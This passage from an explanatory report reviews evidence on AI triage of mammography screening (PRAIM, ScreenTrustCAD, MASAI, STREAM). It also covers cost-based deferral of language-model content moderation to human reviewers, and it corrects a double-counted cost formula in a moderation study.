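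ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, tested a third arrangement. One radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers among 58,344 women, and two radiologists reading the same examinations found 250, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that examinations with a high enough AI score went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had selected them. In the GEMINI study, whose design appears in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, senior readers similarly looked again at examinations that only the AI had flagged for recall.

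These two designs supply many of the outcomes that old data lack, because someone follows up the AI's additional findings. They still don't show how radiologists would work if they received only the examinations for which the model's predictions were uncertain.

The closest thing to a test of a coverage curve is a calculation within PRAIM. Eisemann and colleagues estimated the results if nobody had read the 56.7% of examinations that the AI tagged normal. Detection would have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% in the actual study, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower. In the AI group, leaving these examinations unread would have missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers and avoided 1,905 of the 11,603 recalls.

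The size of the loss depends on whose readings go into the calculation. In the control group, the AI tagged 107,164 examinations as normal, but the radiologists' own software did not show them the tag. They found 25 cancers in these examinations, or 2.1% of the group's cancers. The share was 1.2% in the AI group, where at least one radiologist used the software that showed the tag. Radiologists who saw the tag may have looked less closely at those examinations. The two groups also differed in other ways, and 45 cancers across both groups are too few to be sure. But if the tag did have this effect, a simulation based on AI-supported readings would underestimate how many cancers full automation loses.

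PRAIM can also be used to check a simpler prediction, the number of cases in each group. The developers had set the cutoff on past German data so that 60% of examinations would be tagged normal, but in use 56.7% were. If radiologists had read only the other examinations, they would have read about 8% more than planned, or some 15,000 extra over the whole study. The cutoff for warnings met its target of 1.5%.

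Automating the examinations that the AI tags as normal would reduce reading time by a smaller share than it reduces the number of examinations to read. Radiologists using the AI spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination tagged normal and 67 seconds on any other, so the normal ones made up 59.4% of that group's examinations but only about 46% of its reading time.

A simulated curve can also go out of date before a trial ends. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, the two versions barely differed (44.5% and 45.0%). A system that cleared every examination below the top score would therefore miss about half as many screen-detected cancers with the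 newer version. In PRAIM, the developers updated the AI models three times during the study.

None of these studies confirms or refutes the simulated result of 23.6 recalls and 6.6 cancers per 1,000. To test it, researchers would have to let the model decide its confident cases alone for one of two randomly assigned groups of women, and follow both until the interval cancers appear. Verboom also calls for a prospective trial, partly to measure reading time.

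The evidence better supports using simulated curves to choose what to test. On the same past readings, the uncertainty queue needed far fewer radiologists than the queue of highest scores, and a gap that large would probably remain if radiologists behaved somewhat differently. *The Screening Tomosynthesis Trial with Advanced Reader Methods (STREAM)* describes a similar Dutch plan for three-dimensional mammograms. The researchers will first plot detection against recall rate for several AI products on collected data. They will then test the products with an AUROC within 0.05 of the best with ten radiologists.

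### When a language model should ask a moderator

There is less evidence from content moderation systems in use. The 2026 study by Bachar and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Zefr, is also a simulation, but it accounts for costs. The separate error-predicting model mentioned earlier calculates the review score from the probabilities of the possible answers, the language model's stated confidence, and whether the language model first answered that the evidence or the policy was inconclusive.

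The researchers estimated the cost of a review from reviewers' time and pay, and the cost of a missed error from the business lost when customers leave. These estimates gave the ratio of 0.64 mentioned earlier. The largest saving was on a public set of English texts from OpenAI, with GPT-4o mini as the moderator. It made 135 errors on about 900 test cases, so trusting it every time cost $127. The best standard uncertainty score led to 331 reviews and a reported cost of $132, compared with 148 reviews and a reported cost of $38 for the new method.

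But $38 can't be the full cost. If 135 missed errors cost $127, one costs about $0.94 and a review about $0.60, so 148 reviews alone cost about $89. The discrepancy arises because the cost formula adds the cost of every missed error and every review, then subtracts the cost of each error that reviewers catch. A caught error is already left out of the missed errors, so the formula counts that saving twice.

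Counting it once changes the result considerably. The reported F1 scores imply that the 148 reviews caught about 100 errors. The other 35 errors would cost $33, for a total of about $122, only $5 less than trusting the model every time. The new method is still much cheaper than the standard uncertainty score, which would cost about $220.

The same correction applies to the earlier video example, where the 163 reviews alone would cost about $97, more than the reported total of $80. Trusting the model every time is therefore ahead by more than it first appeared.

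The double counting also affects which cases go to review. The published formula makes review look worthwhile when the chance of error is above 32%, but the true break-even point is 64%, so a cutoff chosen with the formula would tend to send too many cases to people.

Even the corrected costs assume perfect reviewers. Bachar and colleagues also removed some of the correct verdicts from their data and chose how many errors each test set contained. Live traffic would have a different error rate, which affects review efficiency.

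Published platform figures don't show how well such systems work in practice. Neither TikTok's precision figure nor Meta's comparison of its AI with people, both cited near the start, gives an error rate for automated and human decisions together. A platform could measure this rate by applying the blind relabelling described in the previous section to a random sample of all final decisions, including decisions to leave posts up.
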